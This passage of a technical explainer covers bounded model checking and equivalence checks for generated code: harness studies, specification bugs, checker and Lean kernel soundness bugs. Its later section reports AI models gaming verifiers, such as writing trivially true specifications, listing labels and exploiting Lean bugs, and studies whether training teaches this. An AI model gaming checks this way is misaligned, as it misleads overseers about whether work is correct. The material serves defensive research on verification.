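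Checking whether the Atari Pong policy, a decision tree, ever loses would have required a model of how the game behaves, which was not available. The check covered only how much a state could change before the tree chose a different action, and it took under three seconds for each of five states. For a separately trained neural network, Reluplex, an early neural network verifier, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of those states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

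Imitation can fail on harder tasks. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the resulting tree performs poorly when no tree can approximate the network well. The trees can also be large. VIPER's tree for controlling a simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes to score almost as well as the network, and Bastani and colleagues reported no safety proof for it. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not always perform as well as possible for their size, so smaller trees may sometimes be enough.

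### Sorting routines found by AlphaDev

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev searched for fast machine-code routines that sort a few numbers. It scored each candidate partly by running it on test lists and comparing the results with the correctly sorted lists. For a routine that sorts exactly three numbers, a small set of tests can prove it correct.

Three numbers can be in 13 different orders if ties count: six with no ties, six with exactly two equal numbers, and one with all three equal. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) uses these 13 patterns as test cases. If a routine only compares and copies the numbers, two lists with the same pattern give the same result in every comparison, so the routine copies the same positions in both. If it sorts one list, it also sorts the other. For such a routine, 13 tests therefore cover every possible list of three numbers.

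The tests need to include ties. A routine for two numbers, a and b, might set the smaller result to a if a < b and to b if a > b. This works when the numbers differ, but when they are equal, neither condition holds and the routine never sets the result.

The 0–1 principle reduces the tests to the eight lists of three zeros and ones, but only for comparator networks. AlphaDev's routines use *conditional moves*, instructions that copy a value only if an earlier comparison gave a certain result. *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items* (2019) shows how to build a comparator from them, but a program can also combine them in other ways. For example, it could sort lists that contain a repeated number and leave all others unchanged. That program would pass all eight tests but fail on 3, 1, 2.

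The 13 tests aren't enough if the routine does arithmetic on the numbers or compares them with a constant such as 1,000. Someone has to rule this out by reading its instructions, which is easy for such short programs. The argument also fails for floating-point data that includes NaN ("not a number"), because NaN is not smaller than, equal to or larger than any number.

The number of tests grows with the length of the list, from 75 for four numbers to 541 for five and about 102 million for ten. A routine that accepts lists of any length generally needs a proof instead. *Formal Verification of Hardware Synthesis* (2013) gives such a proof for a program that generates sorting circuits for any power-of-two length.

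None of this shows that a routine is as fast as possible. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* presents an ordinary C++ routine that took about 6% less time than AlphaDev's in its author's benchmark.

### AlphaEvolve's circuit change

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, uses language models to improve programs. The models propose changes to existing code, an evaluator runs and scores the resulting programs, and AlphaEvolve keeps only the best correct ones to change further (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). The user typically supplies the evaluator (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

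"Correct" here means that the program passed the evaluator. This matters more in a search than in an ordinary test, because the search tries many programs and favours those with high scores. If an evaluator for three-number sorting tested programs only on zeros and ones and rewarded short ones, the search could well return a program that is shorter because it fails on inputs with three different numbers.

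Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips by removing unnecessary bits, and that the change had to pass verification that the circuit still worked correctly. If a circuit has no memory, a solver can compare its old and new versions on every possible input, as it can with loop-free code. If some bits are unnecessary only because the rest of the chip never sends certain values, the check has to exclude those values, and its result depends on the rest of the chip staying the same.

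A proof of equivalence at one bit width may not hold at another. *EquivFusion* (2026) compares a circuit with a reference written in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The solver proved the two equivalent with 8-bit inputs and outputs, but found a difference after the researchers extended both designs to 32-bit outputs.

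## What working projects check, and the mistakes found in their specifications

Researchers set up most of the checks described so far, but software projects also run bounded checks as part of ordinary development. Kolyakov and colleagues published a study of 2,005 such checks in November 2026. People wrote nearly all of them, so they show the habits that a language model is likely to copy when asked to write a harness.

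Kolyakov and colleagues searched public code for projects that use CBMC or Kani and found 1,602 candidates. After they removed copies, tutorials and benchmarks, 457 remained, and they picked 12 for each tool, favouring popular and mature projects in different fields. The 24 include a Bitcoin library, a streaming database and two libraries for cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. Ten of the 12 CBMC projects come from Amazon or from FreeRTOS, an Amazon-maintained operating system for small devices, so the CBMC results largely reflect one company's approach. Commit histories showed signs of AI help for 5.2% of the checks, all in three projects, but undisclosed use would not appear there.

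Scripts measured each harness and its settings, then ran it, at first with limits of 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory. One researcher read three projects by hand to identify the properties their harnesses specify. GPT-6.1-sol classified the rest and passed unclear cases back to the researcher. A second instance of the model matched 97% of the classifications in a sample of 193 harnesses, but two instances of the same model may well make the same mistakes.

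### Small harnesses, small bounds

The median harness has seven lines, and three quarters have fewer than 15. The two tools' users differ more in how they restrict a check:

| | CBMC | Kani |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of checks | 1,320 | 685 |
| Restrict the inputs with a precondition | 79% | 33% |
| Replace a function with a model | 45% | 5% |
| Set an explicit loop bound | 69% | 25% |

Overall, 54% of the checks set an explicit loop bound, and the median of the largest bound in each is two, which allows only one iteration of a loop. However, all 24 projects use unwinding assertions, and only two checks failed because a bound was too small. In most of the others, the loops must therefore finish within the bound under the harness's assumptions. For example, the harness may supply a list with a single element or replace the function that contains the loop. The restriction is then in the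 input class D or the environment model M, so a reader who looks only at the bound k will miss it.

Loop invariants would remove the need for a bound, but only the two cryptography libraries and the timekeeping library hifitime have any.

About half of the function models are contracts that another check has proved for the real function. Another 39% are stand-ins written in the harness file. The models in a check have a median total length of nine lines. A wrong stand-in can hide a bug, yet only one project, the virtual-machine monitor Firecracker, states properties that its models must satisfy. One of its harnesses checks that the stand-in for the system clock never runs backwards.

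The properties that projects check depend heavily on their tools' default settings. CBMC has 17 built-in properties and Kani has 11, and each tool enables eight by default. The CBMC projects enable 97% of the default properties but 53% of the optional ones. The Kani projects enable all of the default properties and none of the optional ones. Only two CBMC projects check for memory leaks. FreeRTOS lacks some newer default checks because it uses an older version of CBMC.

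Most projects also state properties of their own. Those closest to an equivalence check relate a function's result to its inputs. For example, one Amazon harness requires an addition function to return the exact sum if it fits in 64 bits and the largest 64-bit number otherwise. Every Kani project has such properties, but only half of the CBMC projects do. In the other half, a function could return a wrong number within the permitted range and still pass.

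The median check covers 98% of the lines it could reach and takes 0.62 seconds. But the projects contain between 35 and 12,570 functions, and no project's checks together execute code in more than 264 of them. Checks cover a smaller share of the functions in larger projects. Kolyakov and colleagues could not tell whether people keep their harnesses and bounds small because small ones are enough for the property or because larger checks would take too long.

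### Specifications that say something else

While classifying the properties, GPT-6.1-sol flagged any that seemed to differ from what their writers intended. A researcher reviewed each flagged property and confirmed errors in 35 harnesses from ten projects. All but one of these harnesses passed despite their errors. The number of errors may be higher, because the researcher reviewed only what the model had flagged.

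One error is in mlkem-native, one of the two cryptography libraries. A function should copy the array x into the array r if b is 0, and leave r as it was otherwise. Its contract says that after the call, for every position i,

```
r[i] == (b == 0 ? x[i] : old(r)[i])
```

Here `old(r)` is supposed to give the contents of the array r before the call. But r is a pointer, so `old(r)` saves the array's address and not the numbers in it. The address stays the same during the call, so `old(r)[i]` reads the current value of `r[i]`. When b is not 0, the contract compares `r[i]` with itself, and the check passes even if r held 5 and 6 and a faulty function overwrote them with zeros. Eight harnesses contained this kind of error.

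Another is in s2n-tls, Amazon's implementation of the TLS protocol, where a harness checks that a function has combined two bytes into one number:

```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

C evaluates `==` before `|`, so this assertion first compares `lo` with the result, which gives 1 or 0, and then combines that with the upper byte. An assertion fails only when its value is 0, which cannot happen here unless `hi` is 0, so this one tests the function on only one in 256 pairs of bytes. For the bytes 1 and 2, for example, the correct result is 258, but the assertion accepts any number. Moving one bracket would fix the assertion.

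The third example comes from a Rust library for working with x86 processors. Its harness supports two proofs, one for addresses on which a function should panic and one for addresses on which it should return normally:

```rust
let p = addr != A || addr != B;     // A and B differ
kani::assume(p == panic_mode);
```

No address can equal both A and B, so p is always true. In the proof for normal addresses, `panic_mode` is false, so the assumption requires p to be false as well. No address satisfies it, so the proof passes without checking any input.

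A tool can detect this last error by using the solver to check whether any execution reaches the assertion. This doesn't catch the other two errors, because executions do reach their assertions, and line coverage also looks perfect. Mutants would expose them. If a mutant clears r or always returns 0 and still passes the check, the specification is too weak. Kolyakov and colleagues recommend testing specifications with mutants like these and with bugs from a project's past.

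The remaining errors include harnesses that assign a value with `=` where they should compare with `==`, and one that checks the original, unchanged object instead of its modified copies. The coverage measurements also showed that in eight checks, execution ended before reaching the intended assertions. The functions may all be correct, but these checks are weaker evidence of that than their users believe.

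### Amazon's checks, and a second look at them

*Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2020) describes how Amazon uses CBMC. One full-time engineer and two interns took 24 weeks to check 171 functions in AWS C Common, a library of basic data structures that other Amazon software depends on. They checked for memory errors and some other undefined behaviour, and used unwinding assertions throughout.

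The work exposed 83 problems, of which the team rated 50 as low in severity and two as high. Most (57) were uses of a null pointer. Both high-severity problems were integer overflows. When the library creates a list, for example, it multiplies the number of elements by the size of each. On a 32-bit machine, 2³⁰ elements of 64 bytes need 2³⁶ bytes, but the multiplication keeps only the lowest 32 bits and returns 0. The program then has a list with a recorded length of a billion elements and no memory for any of them.

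The team sent the library's developers a repair for each problem, along with a proof that the repair worked. The developers accepted every repair, typically within five days. Amazon reran the proofs whenever somebody proposed a change, and the median proof took 88 seconds. The developers eventually wrote 89 contracts themselves.

A harness can assume more than real callers guarantee, so Chong and colleagues also put each assumption into the function itself, as an assertion that runs during ordinary tests. If a tested caller breaks the assumption, its test fails. These assertions revealed faulty tests in another Amazon library, but they can't reveal a bad caller that no test exercises.

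This is a company's account of its own work. It counts the bugs the checks found but not the ones they missed, and it doesn't compare the checks with other uses of the same 24 weeks. The tools could not handle code that runs several tasks at once.

Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021) independently reviewed these proofs in *Verifying Verified Code*. They spent a year adapting all 169 harnesses then in the library to a different bounded model checker, SeaHorn, and most of them to a symbolic execution tool. They reported no new bugs in the library but found several in the specifications, some of which had been there for at least two years.

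In one harness, the important assertions were inside an `if` whose condition could never be true because it used "and" instead of "or". CBMC's coverage report showed that the code never ran, but nobody acted on it. Coverage reports are easy to ignore because some lines stay uncovered for good reasons.

Other errors were in the environment models. A stand-in for the function that deletes an entry from a hash table did not reduce the entry count, which hid another mistake in the specification. The definition of a valid buffer also allowed a buffer recorded as having space but with no memory behind it. Amazon's harnesses always supplied memory, so this error went unnoticed until Priya and colleagues let `malloc`, the C function that reserves memory, fail as it can on a real machine. Because of their report, Amazon reviewed all its CBMC proofs and found many similar problems.

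The harness for a function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers, a and b, had a different fault. The function reports an error if the product is too large. In that case the harness should have asserted that a · b was too large, but it asserted that a + b was. To save time, it also restricted a to 0 or 2⁶⁴ − 1, and the wrong assertion holds for these values. SeaHorn was fast enough to do without the restriction and found a counterexample. With a = b = 2³², for instance, the product is too large but the sum is not.

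Amazon corrected the assertion by calling CBMC's built-in overflow test. But when CBMC compiles the library, the multiplication function calls the same built-in test in place of its normal code. The corrected proof therefore compares the test with itself and does not check the code that customers run. The library had a similar substitute for a function that tests whether a block of memory contains only zeros. Checking the real version with SeaHorn revealed undefined behaviour that can make it return the wrong answer, although Priya and colleagues did not know whether this happens in practice.

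Programs that control hardware directly need even more of their environment modelled. *Model checking boot code from AWS data centers* (2018) extends CBMC to handle devices that the program accesses as if they were memory, which was necessary to prove that the code that starts the servers in Amazon's data centres is memory safe.

### Putting known bugs back

Reviewing specifications reveals mistakes in them, but neither the reviews nor the check results show how many bugs the checks miss. Projects fix whatever fails, so the checks in a public repository nearly always pass. In the study by Kolyakov and colleagues, 1,946 of the 1,948 completed checks passed. Measuring missed bugs requires a set of bugs known from another source.

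In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) took 89 such bugs from a public database of security vulnerabilities. All are memory errors in FreeRTOS, Zephyr, Contiki-ng and RIOT, which are operating systems for small devices. These devices lack some of the hardware that protects larger computers from attackers, so their security depends more on the code (FreeRTOS, 2020).

One researcher chose the functions and put the bugs back, usually by removing the check that had fixed them. The others wrote 73 harnesses, knowing that each function had a bug but not what it was. Following a fixed procedure, they started every loop with a bound of 1 and raised a bound only if some reachable line remained uncovered. They then added the weakest assumptions that removed the false alarms. Each harness covered code from one source file where possible and used models for the rest.

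| Result | Bugs |
| --- | --- |
| Found | 66 |
| Found after raising a loop bound | 4 |
| Found after including another source file | 3 |
| Found after allowing longer strings | 1 |
| Missed because CBMC ran out of memory | 10 |
| Missed because CBMC does not support `sprintf` | 2 |
| Missed for other reasons | 3 |

The harnesses found 74% of the bugs. The changes in the next three rows raise this to 83%, but the researchers made them after learning what each bug was, so 74% is the better estimate of what such harnesses would catch in practice.

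Four of the bugs that needed larger bounds involved copying a string into a fixed-size buffer. One or two iterations of the copying loop execute all its lines, but the error appears only when the string is longer than the buffer, so full line coverage is a poor reason to stop raising the bound. Models caused more of the misses. In three cases the faulty memory access was in a file the harness had left out. Six of the ten bugs on which CBMC ran out of memory also required another file, and including it made the check too large for a machine with 188 gigabytes of memory.

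The harnesses also exposed 19 previously unreported bugs. Five, all with severity scores above 8 out of 10, had been repaired by the time of the paper. None of the 19 was in FreeRTOS, probably because its developers had already checked the same functions. The harnesses that the researchers timed took a median of 72 minutes to write.

The detection rate applies only to functions that have a check. Most functions in a large project have none, so the checks must catch a smaller share of all its memory bugs. The experiment also did not measure how often the checks catch functions that return wrong answers, which is the kind of error an equivalence check is meant to detect.

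FreeRTOS had its own harnesses to compare against for eight of these functions. One covered only 11% of the code because it fixed the length of a network packet at an invalid value. Another, for DNS replies, covered 6%. Low coverage doesn't always mean a mistake, though. In 41 checks of the same FreeRTOS networking library, Kolyakov and colleagues found that CBMC had counted placeholders for functions deliberately left out of the check. Excluding those placeholders raised coverage above 50%.

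Amusuo and colleagues briefly tried having language models write the harnesses and found that the models did it poorly. *AutoSOUP* (2026) presents a system that generates harnesses automatically and compares it with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Codex's valid harnesses covered and verified 57.8 lines of code on average. AutoSOUP's covered and verified 88% more, or 155% more when they included more of the surrounding code.

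## Behaviour that a passed check does not cover

A check can miss faults even when its specification is right and its bound is carefully chosen. Some faults appear only beyond the bound. Others affect things the check never compares, such as running time, and a few get through because the checker itself is wrong. These faults matter more when a model produces many candidate programs and people keep the ones that pass.

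### Rare values and long executions

Suppose a generated function copies a list of 128-bit identifiers but corrupts one identifier, K. A random identifier has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being K, so a billion random tests per second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 800 billion of finding the fault. A solver can return K almost at once, because "x equals K" is equivalent to 128 conditions on single bits.

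Suppose instead that the function corrupts the fifteenth identifier in every list. One random test on a list of 15 finds this fault, but a check limited to 14 iterations does not reach it. If the function corrupts the fifteenth identifier only when it equals K, both the random tests and the bounded check miss the fault. Finding it takes a larger bound or an attempt at an unbounded proof. Such an attempt also exposed the mistranslation that needed a string of four billion characters.

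Some rare values are also too hard for a solver to find. If the fault occurs only when a cryptographic hash of x equals a fixed number, the solver has to reverse the hash, which such hashes are designed to prevent. The check would then normally time out rather than pass.

When nobody can prove that a bound is sufficient, one sensible policy is to check well past the size at which the last fault appeared. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes doing this for the rules of two graphics-processor programming languages. All the problems his group found appeared in small examples, and after fixing them, the group found no more in a search of much larger examples. He describes the result as a more systematic version of the confidence that testing gives, so a larger failing example could still exist.

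### Behaviour that checks usually leave out

If an equivalence check covers only runs that finish, the new program can hang on some inputs and still pass. In the bit-counting function, for example, a model might omit the line that turns the lowest 1 into a 0, so the loop never ends when the inputs differ. A check with an unwinding assumption discards those runs and passes, while an unwinding assertion fails at every bound because the loop always has another iteration. So a check that passes with unwinding assertions on every loop also shows that the loops terminate for every input in the class.

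Programs that finish can still be too slow. `reference` and `fast` are equivalent, so a model could replace `fast` with `reference` and pass the check, even though `reference` needs 500 billion comparisons for a list of a million numbers. A harness can catch this if the program counts its steps and the harness asserts a limit, such as at most 32 rounds for the bit-counting loop. The limit does not cover how long each step takes on a real processor.

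A program can also pass the check and still run out of memory. In the Fibonacci example from Rose and Bansal, the local array has n + 2 elements. For n = 10 million it needs 40 megabytes, which is more than the stack usually holds on Linux, so the program would typically crash. Their check passes because it assumes enough stack space. Calculating the maximum stack depth separately, or limiting n, would cover this case.

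A check can miss differences in how two programs call other software, because the harness usually replaces those calls with simple stand-ins. Suppose the reference reads a settings file twice and the new program reads it once and reuses the contents. The two agree if the stand-in always returns the same text. On a real machine, another program may change the file between the two reads, and the results could then differ. Rose and Bansal avoid this by requiring both programs to make the same calls, in the same order and with the same arguments, much as R2C2 does for file operations.

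#### Threads

Two functions that always agree when they run alone can behave differently alongside other threads. Suppose the reference adds up a list in a local variable and writes the total to shared memory once, while the generated version updates the shared total after every number. Both leave the same final total, but another thread may read a partial sum from the generated version. Two threads that take ten steps each can interleave those steps in 184,756 ways, so tests cover only a few of them.

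One remedy is to prove that the threads never interfere. Donaldson's tool GPUVerify does this for programs that run on thousands of threads of a graphics processor. It checks for *data races*, in which two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing forces an order between the accesses. The shared total above has a data race. The equivalence check is still needed alongside this proof, because a program without data races can still compute the wrong result.

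#### Floating-point arithmetic

Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. With ordinary 64-bit numbers, adding

> 10¹⁶, 1, −10¹⁶, 1

from left to right gives 1, because the first 1 is too small to change 10¹⁶. A vector version might add the first and third numbers, then the second and fourth, and combine the results. It would return 2, which happens to be the exact sum. A checker that treats the numbers as exact would pass the change, while one that models the rounding would report a difference. The harness then has to state how large a difference is acceptable.

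Rounding can also affect the check itself. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) uses Lean proofs to support controllers found by search. Its reviewers noticed that floating-point logarithms could make a step bound too small by one. In one case, the calculation gave 10,000 steps instead of the correct 10,001. None of the published bounds had this error, but the project now recalculates every bound with exact arithmetic.

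#### Secrets revealed by timing

A server may compare a 16-byte code from a client with the correct one and stop at the first byte that differs. This comparison passes an equivalence check on outputs, but it takes slightly longer for each correct byte before the first mismatch. An attacker who can measure this time precisely can work out the code one byte at a time, with at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 2¹²⁸.

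A different harness can detect the leak. It runs the generated program twice with the same client input but different secrets, and asserts that both runs take the same branches and access the same memory addresses. The early exit fails this check. A program that passes can still leak through timing, since some processors take longer to multiply or divide certain numbers.

#### Changes made by the compiler

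Even that harness may not cover the behaviour of the compiled program if it checks source code. A compiler can turn branch-free source code into machine code with a branch, because both give the same results. It can also remove code that overwrites a password in a local buffer before a function returns, because nothing reads the buffer again. The password then stays in memory. Neither change breaks the rules of C, so even a correct refinement check down to the machine code can allow both. Programmers have to use operations that the compiler must keep, then inspect the machine code.

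Ordinary compiler bugs are easier to deal with. Donaldson points out that if the compiler for a language such as Dafny generates wrong code, neither verifying nor reviewing the source will reveal it. He and others have found such bugs in Dafny with random tests. Checking the compiled program against the source catches bugs of this kind. Rose and Bansal have done this for C functions of around 100 lines, compiled into optimised machine code of around 200 instructions.

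### Errors in the checker

Solvers and checkers are large programs with bugs of their own. If a solver wrongly reports that a formula has no solution, the checker reports that two different programs agree. The usual way to find such *soundness bugs* is to generate many formulas whose correct answers are known.

Donaldson illustrates one way to do this, *semantic fusion*, with two simple formulas:

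> x > 0 and x > 1
>
> y < 0 and y < 1

Both have solutions. Now introduce z = x + y, and replace one x with z − y and one y with z − x:

> x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1

The new formula looks different, but any solutions of the original formulas still work. For example, x = 2 and y = −1 give z = 1. If a solver reports that the new formula has no solution, the solver has a soundness bug. *Once4All* (2025) searches for bugs in Z3 and cvc5, two widely used SMT solvers, using test generators that a language model helped to write.

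Donaldson's group also tested commercial equivalence checkers that chip designers rely on to approve designs. Their tool, Equifuzz, generates complicated designs that are known to be equivalent to trivial ones. Suppose a design always outputs 5 but the checker reports that it can output 7. This false alarm wastes time but doesn't let a faulty design through. Equifuzz then runs the checker again to test whether the design always outputs 7. If that check passes, the checker has proved something false. The group found several bugs of both kinds in major products, and the vendors have fixed them.

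Soundness bugs also turn up in normal use. In a comparison by Sun and colleagues, the checker ESBMC, using k-induction, declared one of 29 faulty Linux drivers safe. Still, Donaldson questions how much danger bugs in verification tools pose. Random testing produces strange inputs that people would seldom write, and a bug does harm only if it coincides with a fault in the program.

#### Checking the checker's answer

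Running the two programs can confirm a counterexample but not an answer of "no solution". For that, many SAT solvers can write out their reasoning as a proof. Take this formula, whose four conditions cannot all hold:

> (a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b)

The first two conditions together imply a, and the last two imply not a. A real proof may have millions of such steps, but each is simple enough for a small program to check. The solver can therefore be very complicated, because the small program rejects the proof if the solver's reasoning contains a mistake. This protects only against errors in the solver. If the equivalence checker translated the C code into the wrong formula, the small program still accepts the proof, because the proof is correct for that formula.

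The kernels of proof assistants serve the same purpose, but they have bugs too, and AI systems have become good at finding them. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and the proof assistant Lean accepted it. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, according to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including that two different programs are equivalent. The developers published a fix an hour after his report.

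The September release notes from Lean (2026) describe three more ways to prove a contradiction, which an OpenAI researcher found with the company's internal models. All three need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, which arguably include language models trained to get proofs accepted.

The main precaution is to use a second checker written by other people. One such checker, nanoda, did not have the July bug. But the Lean project warns that a single proof can exploit different bugs in both checkers at once, as Kumar demonstrated, and nanoda accepted one of the three false proofs described in September. Both checkers therefore need to be up to date, and their agreement is strong evidence but not certainty.

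The reliability of a check also depends on how people run the checker. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* originally read a printed report to find a proof's unproved assumptions. A proof could forge that report, and the original audit accepted a proof of a contradiction. A separate program now reads the assumptions directly. *OEIS Open* (2026), which has language models attempt open conjectures, compiles each proof in an isolated environment that the model cannot reach, compares the theorem with its own copy, and checks every step with a fresh kernel. Its results still depend on the kernel, the comparison program and the isolation working correctly.

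### Selecting programs that pass

Donaldson's doubt is reasonable for programs that people write without regard to a checker, but weaker when a model generates many programs and only those that pass are kept. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs for a task. The checker accepts 100 correct programs and rejects 890 faulty ones. It also accepts the other ten, which have faults it misses, such as failing only on lists longer than the bound. Faulty programs then make up 10 of the 110 that pass, or 9%, and all of them have faults that the checker cannot detect.

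On a harder task, the model might write only one correct program and the same ten faulty ones that the checker misses. Then 91% of the programs that pass are faulty, although the checker is no worse. Generating more candidates doesn't lower this share.

Training can make a model more likely to write programs that pass a bounded check but fail beyond its bound. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks each of a model's answers, and training makes accepted answers more likely. Random checker errors tend to average out, but a bounded check makes the same error every time because it accepts every such program. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses such errors mathematically and shows that the reward can rise while the share of correct answers falls.

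Researchers have documented several cases:

- *Re:Form* (2025) rewarded a model when Dafny accepted its specifications for given programs. The model learned to write specifications so weak that they were trivially true.
- *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) asked models to find a general rule behind labelled examples. Some models listed the label of each example instead, which satisfied a verifier that only checked those examples. This happened with models trained on verifiable rewards, such as GPT-5, but not with older models such as GPT-4o, and it was more common on harder tasks.
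- Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug, since fixed, that made Lean report success without properly checking the theorem.
- *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in one project, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition and not a real proof.

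More searching can find more of these errors. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) compared a guided search with sampling whole proofs. The search produced seven more successes that depended on a known Lean loophole than sampling did with 32 attempts per problem, and 11 more than sampling with 128 attempts. All came from one model and two other models produced none, so the effect depends on what the model already tends to write.

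#### Does training teach models to exploit a checker?

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether training teaches a model new ways to exploit a checker or only preserves mistakes the model already made. The study trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 Python tasks. One copy earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. The other had to pass about 105 additional tests per task instead.

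The weaker tests inflated the reward by about eight percentage points. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the additional tests and judged about 48% to be wrong. The rest had failed because of quirks in the tests. But the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. On new tasks, the two copies differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Zhang therefore thinks training selected existing errors and did not teach new ones. The experiment used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, so larger models may behave differently.

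*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) lists studies on both sides of this question. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which provides evidence of real damage, trained models against deliberately weakened verifiers and measured the results with an exact one. Verifiers that accepted answers too readily led to worse true performance in every repetition, although the loss was not always statistically significant. The dispute matters less to somebody deciding whether to use a particular program, because an undetected fault does the same harm whether the model learned it from a weak verifier or was already making it.

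#### Reducing the effect of selection

Some remedies strengthen the check before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing the verifier with many generated inputs. *Re:Form* adds a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference specification. To qualify, the model's precondition must allow every input the reference allows, and on those inputs its postcondition must imply the reference's. The weak postcondition "the result is at least 0" for an absolute-value function does not receive this reward.

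Keeping one check out of training and selection also helps. If a project selects programs with a bound of 8, it can test the survivors with a bound of 20, with another tool, or on long random inputs. A large drop in the pass rate shows that selection favoured programs that pass the first check but fail on cases it doesn't cover. Once developers use the second check to choose programs, they need a third for this test.

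### Running the reference when the check does not apply

If the reference is still available, a program can avoid relying on unverified behaviour by testing each input first:

```python
def guarded(a):
    if len(a) <= 200:        # the verified class
        return fast(a)
    return reference(a)
```

If a check has proved that `fast` and `reference` agree on all lists of up to 200 numbers, the program can send longer lists to `reference`. A fault in `fast` that starts at 201 numbers then can't cause a wrong answer. The condition for calling `fast` must match the check exactly, and the safest way to ensure this is to use the same condition as the assumption in the harness.

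Let p be the share of inputs in the verified class, g the time the test takes, and f and r the average times of the new program and the reference on inputs in that class. The guarded version is faster on average than always running the reference if

> p · (r − f) > g

Testing a list's length takes almost no time, but if the verified class were sorted lists, the test would have to read the whole list. Anyone using the guard also has to maintain two programs, which may be in different languages and need different libraries.

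The guard works poorly when the new program is useful mainly on inputs outside the verified class. On 200 numbers, `reference` makes at most 19,900 comparisons, so there is little time to save. On a million it makes up to 500 billion, which takes more than eight minutes at a billion per second. If one call in a thousand has a list that long, those calls still raise the average time per call by half a second. An attacker could also send long lists on purpose. The guard suits functions whose slow inputs are small enough to verify. If running the reference would take too long, the program can instead reject inputs outside the verified class.

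If a program cannot tell in advance whether an input will exceed the bound, it can count iterations, stop the new program at the limit, and run the reference on a saved copy of the input. This works only if the new program has not yet sent a message, written a file or done anything else that cannot be undone.

The guard doesn't remove the certificate's other limits. If the real `sort` compares numbers by subtraction, the overflow described earlier can still give a wrong answer on a list of only four numbers, and checking the list's length doesn't prevent that. Errors in the reference also remain. If developers fell back to the old Zig version of Bun for unverified inputs, they would bring back the memory errors they had ported the program to remove. The guard can also add a timing leak, because the time `guarded` takes can reveal which program ran.
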